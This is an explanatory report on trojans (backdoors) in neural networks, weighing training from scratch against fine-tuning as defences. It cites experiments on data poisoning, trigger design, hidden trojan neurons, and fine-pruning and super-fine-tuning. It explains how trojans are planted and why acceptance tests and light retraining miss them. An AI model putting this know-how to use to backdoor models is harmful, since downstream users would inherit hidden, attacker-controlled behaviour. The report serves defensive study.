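# Training from scratch versus transfer learning as defences against trojaned neural networks

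## Pre-trained networks, online model services and trojans

A trojan is hidden behaviour that someone deliberately adds to a neural network, either while training it or by editing it afterwards. Many researchers call it a "backdoor". The behaviour appears only when the input contains a secret feature, called the trigger. On every other input the network works as expected, so users can run it for a long time without noticing anything wrong. Trojans became a security question because most people who use neural networks do not train their own. They start from a network that a company, a university or an unknown volunteer has already trained, or they pay a service to train or run one, and they get any trojan it contains. The defences differ mainly in how much of other people's work the user continues to rely on.

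### Weights, training and transfer learning

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers. In an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a list of probabilities, one for each class. The class with the highest probability is the network's prediction. The network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the list of numbers from the previous layer by a table of weights *w*, adds a list of biases *b*, and applies a fixed non-linear function φ, so that layer *i* computes *a*ᵢ = φ(*w*ᵢ*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *b*ᵢ). People often use "the weights" to mean both the weights and the biases. The architecture is the number and size of the layers, which the designer chooses in advance.

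Training is the search for good weights. The trainer starts with random weights, then repeatedly runs labelled examples through the network, measures with a loss function how far the outputs are from the correct labels, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the total loss. The trainer is looking for the weights θ that minimise the sum of *L*(*F*_θ(*x*), *z*) over all training examples, where *x* is an input, *z* its correct label and *F*_θ the network with weights θ. Nobody can solve this problem exactly at realistic sizes, and the approximate methods that trainers use need a great deal of computing. Running the finished network on new inputs, which is called inference, takes considerably less computing than training, as Toussaint and Ding (2020) point out in *Machine Learning Systems for Intelligent Services in the Internet of Things*. This difference explains why so many people are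 happy to run networks that they would never train.

A pre-trained model is a network that someone else has trained and offers for reuse. Transfer learning adapts such a model to a new task. It works because much of what a network computes is not specific to one task. The early layers of an image network, for example, typically respond to edges and patches of colour, which are useful for classifying both flowers and cars. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which introduced the attack most later work builds on, states that transfer learning often takes only a few hours on a single graphics processor, while training from scratch can take weeks on many.

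Fine-tuning means training some or all of a downloaded model's weights further on the user's own data. The user has to decide how much of the model to retrain. Retraining only the last layers takes less computation. The user replaces the final layer, which has the wrong number of classes for the new task, with a new one that has random weights, and trains it, perhaps together with one or two layers before it. All earlier layers are frozen, so their weights stay exactly as downloaded. Alternatively, the user can train all the weights, starting from the downloaded values. Every weight may then change, though many usually end up close to where they began.

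Users of large language models often train an adapter, a small set of additional weights, and leave the original weights unchanged. *hf derivatives monthly*, a table on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, records 134,553 published models derived from Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Of these, 94,320 are adapters and 28,908 are fine-tuned models. The table omits adaptations that people don't publish, but it suggests that most published reuse of this family leaves the original weights unchanged.

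### What users of an online model service can see and change

Online model services come in three kinds, and they differ in how much the user gets to look at.

A model hub is a public website from which people download pre-trained models. Hub users see the most of a model. A model's page on Hugging Face can hold the weights, configuration files, program code, a descriptive "model card" and evaluation results, according to the Italian technology site ilsoftware.it in *NVIDIA acquista Hugging Face?*. The user can open all of these, run the model offline, record what each neuron does, and alter any weight. However, the user cannot check from the download how the weights were produced. A publisher may list the training data, but the user cannot confirm from the weights that the list is complete. Hubs also do not necessarily choose their publishers. Any member of Hugging Face can post a model,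 according to the French outlet Clubic in *Hugging Face : les cyberattaques pourraient menacer les IA open source*.

With a training service, the customer sends data, and often a description of the architecture, and the provider trains the model. Google and Microsoft already sold such services in 2017. Fireworks, which trains and runs open models for its customers, is a more recent example. Customers know what data they sent, and if they receive the weights they can examine and retrain them as they could a downloaded model, but they cannot observe the training run. An attack could also come from someone other than the provider. Clubic reports that intruders who broke into Fireworks in October 2026 saw some customers' datasets and unfinished model weights. It does not report tampering, but an intruder who could also write to those files would be in the same position as a dishonest trainer.

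A hosted model gives the user the least control. The provider keeps the weights on its own machines, and the user sends inputs and receives outputs through an API, an interface by which one program calls another. Toussaint and Ding describe this as the usual arrangement for connected devices, whose own processors are too weak for the work. The user controls only the input and what to do with the output. The user cannot freeze layers, retrain them or inspect neurons unless the provider offers it, and cannot directly check whether the provider has changed the model. The kinds also overlap. Hugging Face lets its users call thousands of its models through outside computing companies, and those users depend on both the model's publisher and the company that runs it.

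### How widely people reuse models

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) calls Hugging Face the primary global platform for sharing open-weight models since 2019. In 2017, Gu and colleagues found 39 models in the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular hub. Hugging Face had a little over 2.26 million models at the end of 2025, according to ilsoftware.it, and its *Models* page listed 3,192,960 in late October 2026. The Associated Press reported in *Nvidia to spend $13 billion on Hugging Face* (2026) that more than 18 million people and over 200,000 companies use the platform, but these figures come from Nvidia, the chip maker that is buying it.

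A large share of the three million models were adapted from other models on the same site, some of them adaptations themselves, rather than trained from random weights. By the end of November 2026, more than 170,000 models were derived from Qwen alone, according to *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of Hugging Face's autumn report. Researchers also reuse models. At the latest editions of the three main machine-learning conferences, papers that used only open-weight models outnumbered those that used only closed ones by three to one.

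Model use is also very uneven. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year figures, reports that 1.5% of repositories receive 99.2% of all downloads, while 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. Thirteen of the 25 most downloaded models date from 2022. Downloads are a rough measure of use, since one automated system can fetch the same file thousands of times. But if the proportions are even roughly right, a trojan in one of a few old and popular models would reach far more systems than a trojan in a typical upload, and an attacker who publishes under an unknown name must first find an audience.

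### Trojans and triggers

Gu and colleagues explain how a network can hide a second behaviour by describing two networks side by side. One classifies traffic signs, and the other only checks whether a certain sticker is in the picture. A small third part outputs the first network's answer unless the sticker is present, in which case it outputs whatever the attacker wants. They note that a customer who has specified the architecture would notice two extra networks, so the attacker has to find weights that make the customer's own architecture do all three jobs at once. Ordinary training finds such weights without much trouble.

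Attackers usually insert a trojan by data poisoning. The attacker copies some of the training examples, adds the trigger to the copies, gives them the label that the trigger should produce, and trains the network on the mixture. In Gu and colleagues' experiments with handwritten digits, the attack still succeeded when these copies made up only 10% of the training set. Anyone who trains on poisoned data gets a trojaned network, even if they collected the data in good faith. *A Survey of Neural Trojan Attacks and Defenses in Deep Learning* (Wang, Hassan and Akhtar, 2022) therefore lists third-party data as one route for trojans, alongside outside computing services and pre-trained models. The survey also describes attackers who search the finished network for suitable weights and change them directly, without any training data, and others who leave the weights alone and alter the operations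 that the network performs on them.

A trigger can be almost anything that an input may contain, such as a sticker on a sign, a phrase in a text, a comment in computer code or even a single bright pixel. Researchers have hidden image triggers in reflections, in faint patterns blended over the whole picture, and in slight warping of the image. Wang and colleagues note that triggers that are harder for people to see have usually worked less reliably, although several newer attacks reportedly avoid this loss. Trojans differ in origin from adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered minutely so that a clean network misclassifies them. A trojan attacker creates the weakness and chooses the trigger, rather than exploiting an error that nobody planted.

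Clean accuracy is a trojaned network's accuracy on inputs without the trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the network does what the attacker wants. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular output, such as "speed limit" for a stop sign, while in an untargeted attack any wrong output counts. The attacker wants both measures to be high. Clean accuracy matters to the attacker as much as to the user, because nobody will use a network that performs badly on ordinary inputs.

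### The two threat models of BadNets

A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what the attacker can do and what the victim checks. Gu and colleagues describe two threat models, and much of the later argument over defences depends on the difference between them.

In outsourced training, a user sends a trainer the training data and a description of the network (the number and size of its layers and its non-linear function). The trainer sends back weights. Because the user does not fully trust the trainer, they keep aside some labelled examples, called the held-out or validation set, which the trainer never sees. The user accepts the network only if its accuracy on this set reaches a threshold *a*\*, which may come from experience with the task, a simpler model trained in-house, or the contract. The attacker is the trainer, who may add poisoned examples, change the settings of the training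 algorithm or set weights by hand. The network the attacker returns must still have the requested architecture and reach the accuracy threshold.

In the transfer-learning threat model, the attacker trains a trojaned network for some task and uploads it to a hub. The user downloads it, perhaps checks its accuracy on the original task's public validation data, and then adapts it to a new task using data that the attacker has never touched. For the attack to work, the adapted network must be accurate on the new task but misbehave when the trigger appears in the new kind of input. The user's retraining makes this harder because it may undo the attacker's work. In the one case that Gu and colleagues tried, the trojan survived but was less effective.

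### Why the acceptance test cannot reveal a trojan

Accuracy on held-out data is the number of correct answers divided by the number of examples. The held-out examples are ordinary inputs without the trigger, so accuracy does not measure how the network responds to the trigger. A clean network and a trojaned one that agree on all ordinary inputs therefore get the same score. Even if one image in a thousand happened to carry the trigger, the trojan could lower the score by at most a tenth of a percentage point, less than the expected difference between two clean training runs.

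A stricter threshold does not solve the problem, because a trojan need not reduce accuracy on clean images. In one attack, Gu and colleagues trained a digit classifier to add one to every digit when a bright pixel, the trigger, appeared in the bottom right corner. They had checked that this corner was dark in all the original images. The trojaned network's average error on clean images was 0.48%, against 0.50% for the network without the trojan, so a user choosing between them by validation accuracy would have picked the trojaned one. On images with the trigger, it output the attacker's chosen label more than 99% of the time.

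Users could add stickers to their test images, but they do not know which sticker to use. Even if the sticker could only be a black-and-white patch of four by four pixels on a 28 by 28 digit image, there would be 65,536 patches and 625 positions, or about 41 million candidates, and the user would have to try each one on several images. Networks often react to patches similar to the right one as well, so the real search is easier than trying every candidate. However, the attacker can also use larger pictures, colours, or patterns that cover the whole image.

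### The traffic-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues then carried out the outsourced-training attack on traffic-sign detection, where a mistake could kill someone. They used Faster R-CNN, a standard object-detection network that first finds regions that may contain a sign and then classifies each one. The data were 8,612 photographs of American roads, marked with the position and class of each sign: stop sign, speed limit or warning. The triggers were a yellow square and pictures of a bomb and a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed at the bottom of the sign. For the main attack, they pasted a trigger onto copies of the stop signs, scaled it in proportion to the sign, and changed the label to "speed limit". They did not change the network's architecture.

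| Network | Average clean accuracy | Stop signs with trigger classified as speed limits (ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest network | 90.0% | not measured |
| Yellow-square trojan | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb trojan | 87.1% | 94.2% |
| Flower trojan | 90.2% | 93.7% |

The yellow square trojan lowered average accuracy by 0.7 percentage points and made the network classify nine out of ten stop signs with the sticker as speed limits. The network with the flower trojan scored slightly higher than the network without a trojan. The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the trojaned network classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This test of one sign shows only that the trigger can work outside edited images.

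Nearly all of the effect comes from the training, though the sticker does some harm on its own. A second attack trained the network to give a random wrong class for any sign with the yellow square. The trojaned network classified only 1.3% of signs with the square correctly. A network without the trojan classified 82.0% of them correctly, eight percentage points below its accuracy on signs without the square.

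The averages hide a drop in accuracy on clean speed-limit signs. The trojan-free network classified 88.3% of them correctly, compared with 82.9% for the yellow-square network and 76.3% for the bomb network. A user who checked each class separately and had a trojan-free network for comparison would have had reason to be suspicious. But someone who outsources training normally has no such network, and a weak class has many innocent explanations, the most common being too few examples. The test can show that a network performs poorly but not whether a trojan is the cause, and it gives no warning of the flower trojan.

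### Trojans and malware

Downloaded models can carry ordinary malware as well as trojans. A model's page may include program code, and some file formats for weights can contain instructions that the computer executes when it loads the file. Such malware can steal passwords or open the system to an intruder, just as malware in a spreadsheet could. Hugging Face scans its repositories for malware, but its documentation still tells users to take care not to run malicious code, as the Brazilian magazine Exame notes in *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026).

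A trojan needs no malicious code. The one in the traffic-sign network consists only of weights, which the computer multiplies and adds as it would any network's weights, so a malware scanner has nothing to find. Other precautions against malware also do little against trojans. Running a model on an isolated computer limits the damage from malware in its file, but the network will still classify the stop sign as a speed limit. With a hosted model, the user never runs malware in the file because they never load it, but a trojan affects the outputs just as it would in a downloaded model.

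### The user's choice

Anyone who needs a neural network has to decide how far to rely on training done by others. Some users may avoid third-party weights entirely and train their network from random values. Others may retrain a pre-trained model on data they believe to be clean, expecting this to remove a trojan or make it harmless. Users may also reuse a model largely unchanged, but only if they have verified its source or someone has inspected its weights.

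## The case for training a network from scratch

A trojan in a supplier's weights can harm only people who use those weights. In *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a trojan that simple statistics did not reveal and that fine-tuning did not remove without a loss of accuracy. They concluded that the fundamental way to avoid such attacks is either to use no pre-trained model from an untrusted source or to find strong detection methods. They were doubtful about detection because it is hard to explain what a pre-trained network does.

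Their attack targets users who freeze a model's convolutional layers, which turn pixels into general features, and train only new final layers. The attacker has trained those convolutional layers together with a second network, the generator. The generator takes a picture of whatever the attacker wants the victim's network to detect and produces a small patch. When someone places the patch on another image, the convolutional layers output roughly the features of the attacker's picture. A patch made from a photograph of a guinea pig can make an animal classifier label a bird as a guinea pig, even though the attacker created the trojan without knowing which animals the classifier would have to recognise.

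### Why there is no trojan to inherit

Suppose an attacker has chosen a trigger *t*. Training from scratch computes the final weights θ = *P*(θ₀, *D*, *r*), where *P* is the training program, θ₀ the random initial weights, *D* the training data and *r* the random choices *P* makes during training, such as the order of the examples. The user's computer generates θ₀ and *r* at random, independently of *t*. If *D* and *P* are also statistically independent of *t*, then so is θ, and the network will respond to the trigger as it would to any similar pattern that nobody had chosen for a purpose. Training from scratch uses no supplier's weights, so the user has no trojan inherited from them to detect or remove.

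The pattern can still affect the network's output, because a patch may cover something important and some patterns confuse any network. Ji and colleagues measured this effect by putting their patches on photographs of five kinds of flowers. A trojaned network gave the attacker's chosen label for 38.15% of the photographs, while a clean network did so for 3.14%. The clean network still named the right flower 87.24% of the time, compared with 91.70% without the patches. This network was pre-trained rather than trained from scratch, but nobody had trained it to respond to the patches, which is the condition that matters here. The argument also does not cover adversarial examples, since an attacker can look for those after training.

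The same equation describes fine-tuning, except that θ₀ is the downloaded weights, which may depend on *t*. Whether the final weights still depend on *t* is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between trojans, datasets and training settings.

### What the user of a downloaded model depends on

*PoTrojan* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2018) illustrates why clean data may leave a trojan untouched. Zou and colleagues added one or three neurons to two well-known image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG16, without changing any existing weights. The trojan neuron outputs 1 when the network receives one particular picture and 0 otherwise. When it outputs 1, its connections to the next layer push the network towards the attacker's label. They tried five trigger pictures, with the trojan at each layer in turn. Every trigger picture activated its own trojan, and none of 1,000 other pictures activated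 any of them.

The trojan neuron adds its output *A*, multiplied by a connection weight ξ, to the next layer. *A* is 0 on every clean example, so changing ξ does not affect the loss, and the training algorithm gets no signal to change it. Retraining the earlier layers might still disable the trojan, since the neuron responds only to an almost exact match, but the user could not tell from the network's accuracy whether it had. Zou and colleagues assume that the supplier delivers the model as compiled code or as a chip, which hides the extra neurons from the user. A user who can open the model and knows its intended architecture could detect them by counting the neurons.

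Anyone who reuses a model of doubtful origin therefore needs a removal method or a detector that works without knowledge of the trigger. Ji and colleagues tried to remove their own trojan by retraining all the layers on clean flower photographs. Large changes to the weights removed it but reduced accuracy on clean data, while smaller changes improved accuracy but left part of the trojan in place. A user, who sees only the accuracy, would naturally choose the smaller changes. They also compared the distributions of weights and of neuron outputs in clean and trojaned networks and found no clear difference. These were crude tests of a single kind of trojan. Later detectors are more sophisticated, but their users still don't know what to look for.

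Such methods also need access and data that the user may not have. *Expose Before You Defend* (2024), a framework for finding and removing trojans, assumes that the defender has full access to the model and a small set (about 1%) of clean data from the same distribution as the training data. Users of a hosted model do not have full access, and someone who downloads a model with undisclosed training data may struggle to find a suitable sample.

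People who train their own networks have more ways to defend against trojans, even if they doubt their data. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) contrasts defenders who control training, and can see both the data and the algorithm, with those who receive only a finished model. The first group can discard suspicious examples or change how the network learns from them. *Trap and Replace* (2022) describes a defence that confines the trojan to a small part of the network during training, then replaces that part. It works only for defenders who train the network themselves and have a small clean dataset.

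### Who has most reason to train their own network

Zou and colleagues say companies buy pre-trained models because they lack the huge number of training examples needed or want to save money. The case for training from scratch is strongest for companies that have enough examples and little need to save money.

One such case is a small network for a narrow task, such as reading handwritten digits, which an ordinary computer can train quickly. Ji and colleagues found that their trojan was weaker in smaller networks, which have less spare capacity for a second behaviour. In VGG16, a large network, the trojan reduced clean accuracy by 1.0 percentage points and produced the attacker's chosen label, one of 1,000, for 50% of images with a patch. In MobileNet-V2, a network designed for phones, it reduced clean accuracy by 2.5 points and succeeded 31% of the time. They therefore suggest smaller models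 as a partial precaution for people who reuse trained networks. This weakens the case for training small networks from scratch, even though they are the easiest to train, but only slightly, because a trojan with one fixed trigger needs far less capacity than theirs. The digit classifier that Gu and colleagues attacked was much smaller than MobileNet-V2, yet their trojan almost always worked.

Training from scratch can also suit organisations with plenty of their own data. *Trap and Replace* points out that a network trained on a large internal dataset can be better than a third party's if the third party had fewer examples or examples of a different kind. A factory with years of photographs of its own faulty parts, for instance, may lose little accuracy, or even gain some, by training its own network instead of starting from one trained on holiday pictures.

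The third case is an organisation for which a single failure would be very costly. Let *p* be the probability that a trojan causes a serious failure if the organisation reuses a model, *q* the probability if it trains its own, *L* the loss from such a failure, and *C* the extra cost of training from scratch, including any loss of accuracy. Training from scratch is worthwhile on average if (*p* − *q*)*L* > *C*. If it lowers the probability by one in 10,000, it is worth $10,000 to an organisation that could lose $100 million, and $1 million to one that could lose $10 billion. The calculation's weak point is that *p* is hard to estimate, because a successful trojan goes unnoticed until someone uses it.

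Some organisations of this kind are already helping to build domestic models. South Korea's nuclear power operator and the country's Financial Security Institute belong to a consortium that won a government project for a cybersecurity model in September 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud consortium to develop sovereign AI model for cybersecurity* (2026). Their membership suggests that they are interested in a domestic model, but not that they have decided to avoid all third-party weights.

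### Organisations that train their own models

South Korea has gone furthest in making training from scratch a formal requirement. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five consortia to develop national language models and praised them for seeking to build "from scratch", according to The Korea Times' *5 consortia selected to carry out Korea's national AI foundation model project* (2025). The government wants to end the country's dependence on foreign models, which it sees as a matter of economic security as well as technology and culture, according to Digital Today's *'From scratch' debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project*. The ministry's guidance excludes models made by fine-tuning foreign ones, however well they perform.

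The ministry enforced the rule in January 2026 by disqualifying Naver Cloud, a subsidiary of Korea's largest internet company. Naver Cloud had passed the performance tests, but its model used a vision encoder, which converts images into numbers for the language model, from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry also required "sovereign control" without external licensing constraints (The Korea Times, *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race*, 2026). Three teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage, were still in the programme that August (The Korea Times, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*, 2026).

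Switzerland's reasons have more to do with transparency. The technical universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre trained a language model, Apertus, from scratch and published its weights, code and training data. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project, said in EPFL's *A language model built for the public good* that fully open models "enable high-trust applications". *Compliant by design*, an article from the Swiss academy of engineering sciences (SATW), says that users of proprietary models cannot check what data went into them, and that Europe has hardly any alternatives to American and Chinese models. According to EPFL's *Apertus 1.5*, Schlag said when that version was released that the developers were trying to provide "trustworthy, transparent AI", not to compete with the most capable commercial models.

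Companies also cite control over data as a reason to train from scratch. The Japanese telecommunications company NTT (2025) released tsuzumi 2, a language model with 28.6 billion parameters, in October 2025. NTT's *LLM tsuzumi* says the company did not start from an open-source model because it wanted complete control over the training data, and mentions the lawsuits over language models trained on newspaper articles without permission. NTT also cites control over updates and licensing. The American company Arcee AI started training its own Trinity models after adapting models built by others. Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto* says that business customers increasingly ask where a base model came from and what data went into it, and that a fine-tuned model of unknown origin does not satisfy their compliance officers. Arcee sells models, so it has a commercial interest in emphasising this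 concern.

In these statements, the four are worried about foreign dependence, copyright, licences and undisclosed data, and none mentions trojans. Their choices show that some organisations consider control over a model's origins worth paying for, but not that they consider trojans a serious threat.

### All third-party weights or only those from untrusted suppliers

Ji and colleagues advise against models "from an untrusted source", which is a weaker policy than avoiding all third-party weights because it allows downloads from a university or company that the user trusts. The Basel news site Bajour, for example, runs the Swiss model Apertus in its newsroom, and its editor Samuel Hufschmid says that "we know what we're building on". Bajour has not trained anything from scratch, so it relies on the Swiss developers having used clean data, code and machines, and on its copy being the file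 they published. *Expose Before You Defend* warns that an attacker might add a trojan to a popular model and redistribute it.

The Korean rule is stricter, and the Naver case shows what it excludes. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible, said in a briefing reproduced in Inven Global's *LG AI Tops Korea’s Sovereign AI Project* (2026) that using external encoders is common, but that Naver had left the encoder's weights frozen. Naver replied that it had its own encoders and that the external one made up only a small part of the model. The ministry objected on grounds of originality, not security. But a frozen image encoder does the same job as the convolutional layers in which Ji and colleagues put their trojan, and a small part of a network can be enough to corrupt the output of the rest. Once any third-party weights go into the network, its final weights may depend on someone else's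 trigger, and the argument from random initial weights no longer applies.

Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University in Korea, told Digital Today that a country need not insist on training from scratch if it has the right and ability to modify and operate a model independently. This view is reasonable if the danger is that a foreign supplier withdraws a licence. It is less convincing for trojans, because the right to modify a model is of little help to someone who does not know that it contains one.

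### The assumptions behind the argument

The argument from random initial weights assumes clean data, meaning that nobody has chosen, altered or labelled any training examples in a way that depends on a trigger. A user who trains from random weights on their own machines is still vulnerable to data poisoning if they collect examples from people they cannot trust. Data that another model has written or labelled also need care, because that model may itself contain a trojan.

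The code must be clean too, including the training program, the software libraries it uses and the description of the architecture. Zou and colleagues cite an attack published in 2013 that altered an application's program code as well as its training data. Ji and colleagues suggest that an attacker could hide a trojan in the architecture, especially now that automated searches often produce architectures that people find hard to explain. A user who downloads such an architecture and replaces all its weights with random ones might still end up with a trojaned network.

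Finally, the user must control the machines, so that nobody else can change the weights during training or between training and use. A dishonest training service can start from random weights and still add a trojan. The user must also control the hardware, because, as Zou and colleagues note, a few extra transistors can hide a malicious function in a chip without affecting its normal operation. A user who rents computers in a data centre meets this condition only if neither the company that runs them nor anyone who breaks into them tampers with the weights or the training process.

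## The case for reusing a network and retraining it on clean data

People who adapt a pre-trained model to their own task have to train at least part of it anyway. If this training also disables any trojan in the model, they get a defence with little extra work and without having to train from scratch. They need clean data, though far less than training from scratch would take, and they do not need to know the trigger or even whether the model contains a trojan. The attacker usually has to build the trojan without knowing the user's data or training settings.

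### Why clean data can weaken a trojan

Fine-tuning changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on the user's clean examples. The attacker trained the network to respond to the trigger by including inputs that contained it, with the attacker's chosen label, in the original training data. The user's data contain no such inputs, so if the weight changes weaken the trojan, nothing in fine-tuning restores it.

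It will usually rise if the weights change enough. Suppose *L*ₜ was at a minimum when the attacker published the weights θ₀, and fine-tuning then moves the weights by δ. At a minimum the slope is zero, so for small changes

*L*ₜ(θ₀ + δ) ≈ *L*ₜ(θ₀) + ½ δᵀ*H*δ,

where *H* is the matrix of second derivatives of *L*ₜ at θ₀. The last term cannot be negative at a minimum. Fine-tuning may therefore leave the trojan as it was or weaken it, but is unlikely to make it stronger. The effect depends on how far the weights move and on how sensitive the trojan is to the particular weights that move.

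Fine-tuning sometimes barely changes the weights, because the network's loss on the user's clean data is already low. In other cases it changes them without affecting the trojan. For example, the neurons that Zou and colleagues added to AlexNet output zero on clean images, so fine-tuning does not change the weights on their outgoing connections.

A new task makes the first problem less likely, since the clean loss on the new data starts high. It also requires a new final layer, which removes the connection the attacker made between the trojan and a particular label. The trojan may still push all images with the trigger into one class, but the attacker can no longer choose which, as Sha, He and colleagues note in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks* (2022).

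### Why it matters how many layers the user trains

Let *g* be the layers the user freezes and *f* the layers the user trains, so that the network's output for an image *x* is *f*(*g*(*x*)). However long the user trains *f*, *g* will turn an image with the trigger into the same list of numbers as before. Clean examples do not produce this list, so the training does not penalise *f*'s response to it.

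BadEncoder, an attack on image encoders, exploits this in much the same way as Ji and colleagues' trojan. It makes *g* give any image with the trigger nearly the same numbers as a picture of the attacker's choice. Training *f* better does not help, because *g* has already discarded the difference between the images. The user has to retrain *g* to restore it.

Sha and colleagues trained a trojaned encoder on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and adapted it to STL-10, a similar set. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8% when they trained only a new classifier on top of the encoder, but fell to 12.7% within one epoch, a single pass through the data, when they trained all the layers. They call this defence "zero-cost" because many users train all the layers anyway to get better accuracy.

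### An early test on handwritten digits

Researchers proposed retraining as a defence in the same year BadNets appeared. In *Neural Trojans*, Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017) trained ten small networks on 60,000 handwritten digits and 864 images of the digit 4 printed in various computer fonts. The printed 4s were the trigger, and each network was trained to classify them as a different digit. The trojans worked on 99.2% of test images with the trigger. Clean accuracy averaged 97.8%, compared with 98.0% for a network without a trojan.

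The researchers then continued training the networks on clean handwritten digits. After 12,000 examples, a fifth of the original number, the average ASR was 5.9%. This may overstate the trojans' remaining effect, because one of the ten networks was supposed to label the printed 4s as 4, the correct label.

Clean accuracy fell from about 98% to 96%. The network without a trojan lost about as much, so the loss came from retraining, not from removing a trojan. Liu and colleagues suggest that the smaller sample did not represent the digits well. They also point out that the user must be able to change the weights and must know the correct label of every example. Users of a hosted model can rarely change its weights.

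The networks in this experiment had a single hidden layer of 300 neurons, and the trojans came from only 864 images. The user also retrained on the original task, which requires the least change to the weights. Later researchers who tried retraining on clean data with larger networks and other triggers were often less successful.

### Removing idle neurons before fine-tuning

*Fine-Pruning* (K. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) addresses trojans in neurons that clean data do not activate. The user first runs clean inputs through the network and prunes, or removes, the neurons that respond least. The network can do its ordinary task without these neurons, so they are a likely place for a trojan. The user then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data, which also restores some of the accuracy lost in pruning.

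Pruning and fine-tuning complement each other. An attacker who expects pruning can put the trojan into neurons that clean inputs also activate, so that the user cannot remove them without ruining the network. But fine-tuning changes those neurons more than any others.

Later assessments of the method are mixed. Hallaji, Razavi-Far and Saif's survey of attacks and defences, *Federated and Transfer Learning* (2022), reports that pruning combined with fine-tuning reduced the attack success rate to zero in several cases. It also cites evidence that pruning makes some models considerably less accurate. Sha and colleagues question whether pruning is necessary.

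### Whether fine-tuning alone is enough

Sha and colleagues argue that fine-tuning removes trojans if the user trains all the layers and chooses a suitable learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step. They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the learning rate of the original training, with their own method, super-fine-tuning, in which the learning rate repeatedly rises from 0.0003 to 0.1 and falls back. After ten epochs the peak drops to 0.001. The high rates are meant to move the weights away from the trojan, and the low rates to restore accuracy.

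The table gives one example of each of the three situations studied. Here, BadNets means a visible patch, and Blended means a faint pattern over the whole picture.

| Situation | Trojan | ASR before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After super-fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder adapted to a new task | BadEncoder | 99.8% | 12.7% (1 epoch) | not reported |
| Classifier adapted to a new task | BadNets | 94.5% | 22.1% (100 epochs) | 9.6% (3 epochs) |
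| Classifier used for its original task | Blended | 99.8% | 97.8% (100 epochs) | 8.1% |

Sha and colleagues consider 8.1% about what one would expect from clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning was much less effective on the original task than on new ones, even though the user in that case had the network's entire clean training set. Separate tests with fixed learning rates show why. At a rate of 0.0001, the ASR was still high after 100 epochs, while at 0.001 it fell gradually. At 0.1, the trojan disappeared within one epoch, but clean accuracy also fell.

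Other researchers have also found that ordinary fine-tuning changes a network's weights too little. *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification* (2024) fine-tuned networks with four kinds of trojan on all the available clean data. The BadNets trojan weakened, but most of the others kept working because the weights stayed in a "backdoor region" where the trojan's loss was low. Moving the weights further from their initial values weakened trojans without necessarily reducing accuracy on clean data.

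*Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024), a survey, describes two studies with similar results. In one, the size of the weights hardly changed during fine-tuning, and the researchers suspected that the network was stuck in a local minimum. In the other, researchers fine-tuned different parts of the network, separately and together, and found this largely ineffective. They then gave one part random weights and fine-tuned the whole network, with a penalty in the loss if that part's weights resembled the old ones. This is a compromise between reusing the network and training from scratch, since the user gives up some of the supplier's weights and keeps the rest.

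Super-fine-tuning also needs a reasonable amount of clean data. It reduced the ASR of the Blended trojan to 4.4% with 20% of the CIFAR-10 training set, but the ASR was still 95.4% with 10%. Sha and colleagues removed most trojans with this smaller sample by raising the peak learning rate to 0.3, but clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.9% to 88.1%. A user who does not know the trigger cannot measure the ASR, so they would have to accept this loss without knowing whether it was necessary.

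Some trace of the trojan may also remain after fine-tuning. Sha and colleagues used fine-tuning to reduce the ASR of a BadNets trojan from 95.4% to 7.3%, then trained the network on poisoned data again. The ASR rose to 93.5% within two epochs, while a network that had never contained the trojan needed seven epochs to reach a similar level. Trojans also returned easily after the other defences they tried. This is a concern for users who keep updating a model with data from doubtful sources.

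The experiments don't fully support the paper's title. The researchers tested only image classifiers, so the results may not apply to language-model agents. They also left out an attack designed specifically for transfer learning because it had performed poorly in their tests. An attacker who expects retraining may devise a more effective attack than the ones they included.

### Users who can train only the last few layers

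Training all the layers requires enough memory to compute gradients for the whole network. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Transfer Learning*, point out that people with limited computing resources often train only the last few layers, whereas almost all defences assume that the user can train the whole model. Their own defence, Trusted Core Bootstrapping or T-Core, is for a user who has no separate set of clean data and does not know which of three threats they face:

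- In encoder poisoning, the pre-trained encoder contains a trojan and the user's data are clean.
- In dataset poisoning, the encoder is clean and someone has added images with a trigger to the user's data.
- In adaptive poisoning, the attacker has used the same trigger in both, which could happen if the user gets the encoder and the data from the same dishonest provider.

They also consider two independent attackers, one of whom poisons the encoder and the other the data.

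Zhang and colleagues first adapted existing defences to this user and found that they worked badly. Activation Clustering, for example, trains a network on the suspect data and looks for images that form a separate group in its last hidden layer. When training could change only the last layers, the poisoned images no longer formed a clear group. The method found 72% of the images with a BadNets trigger, but the rest still produced an ASR of 76%. It found none of the images with a Blended trigger.

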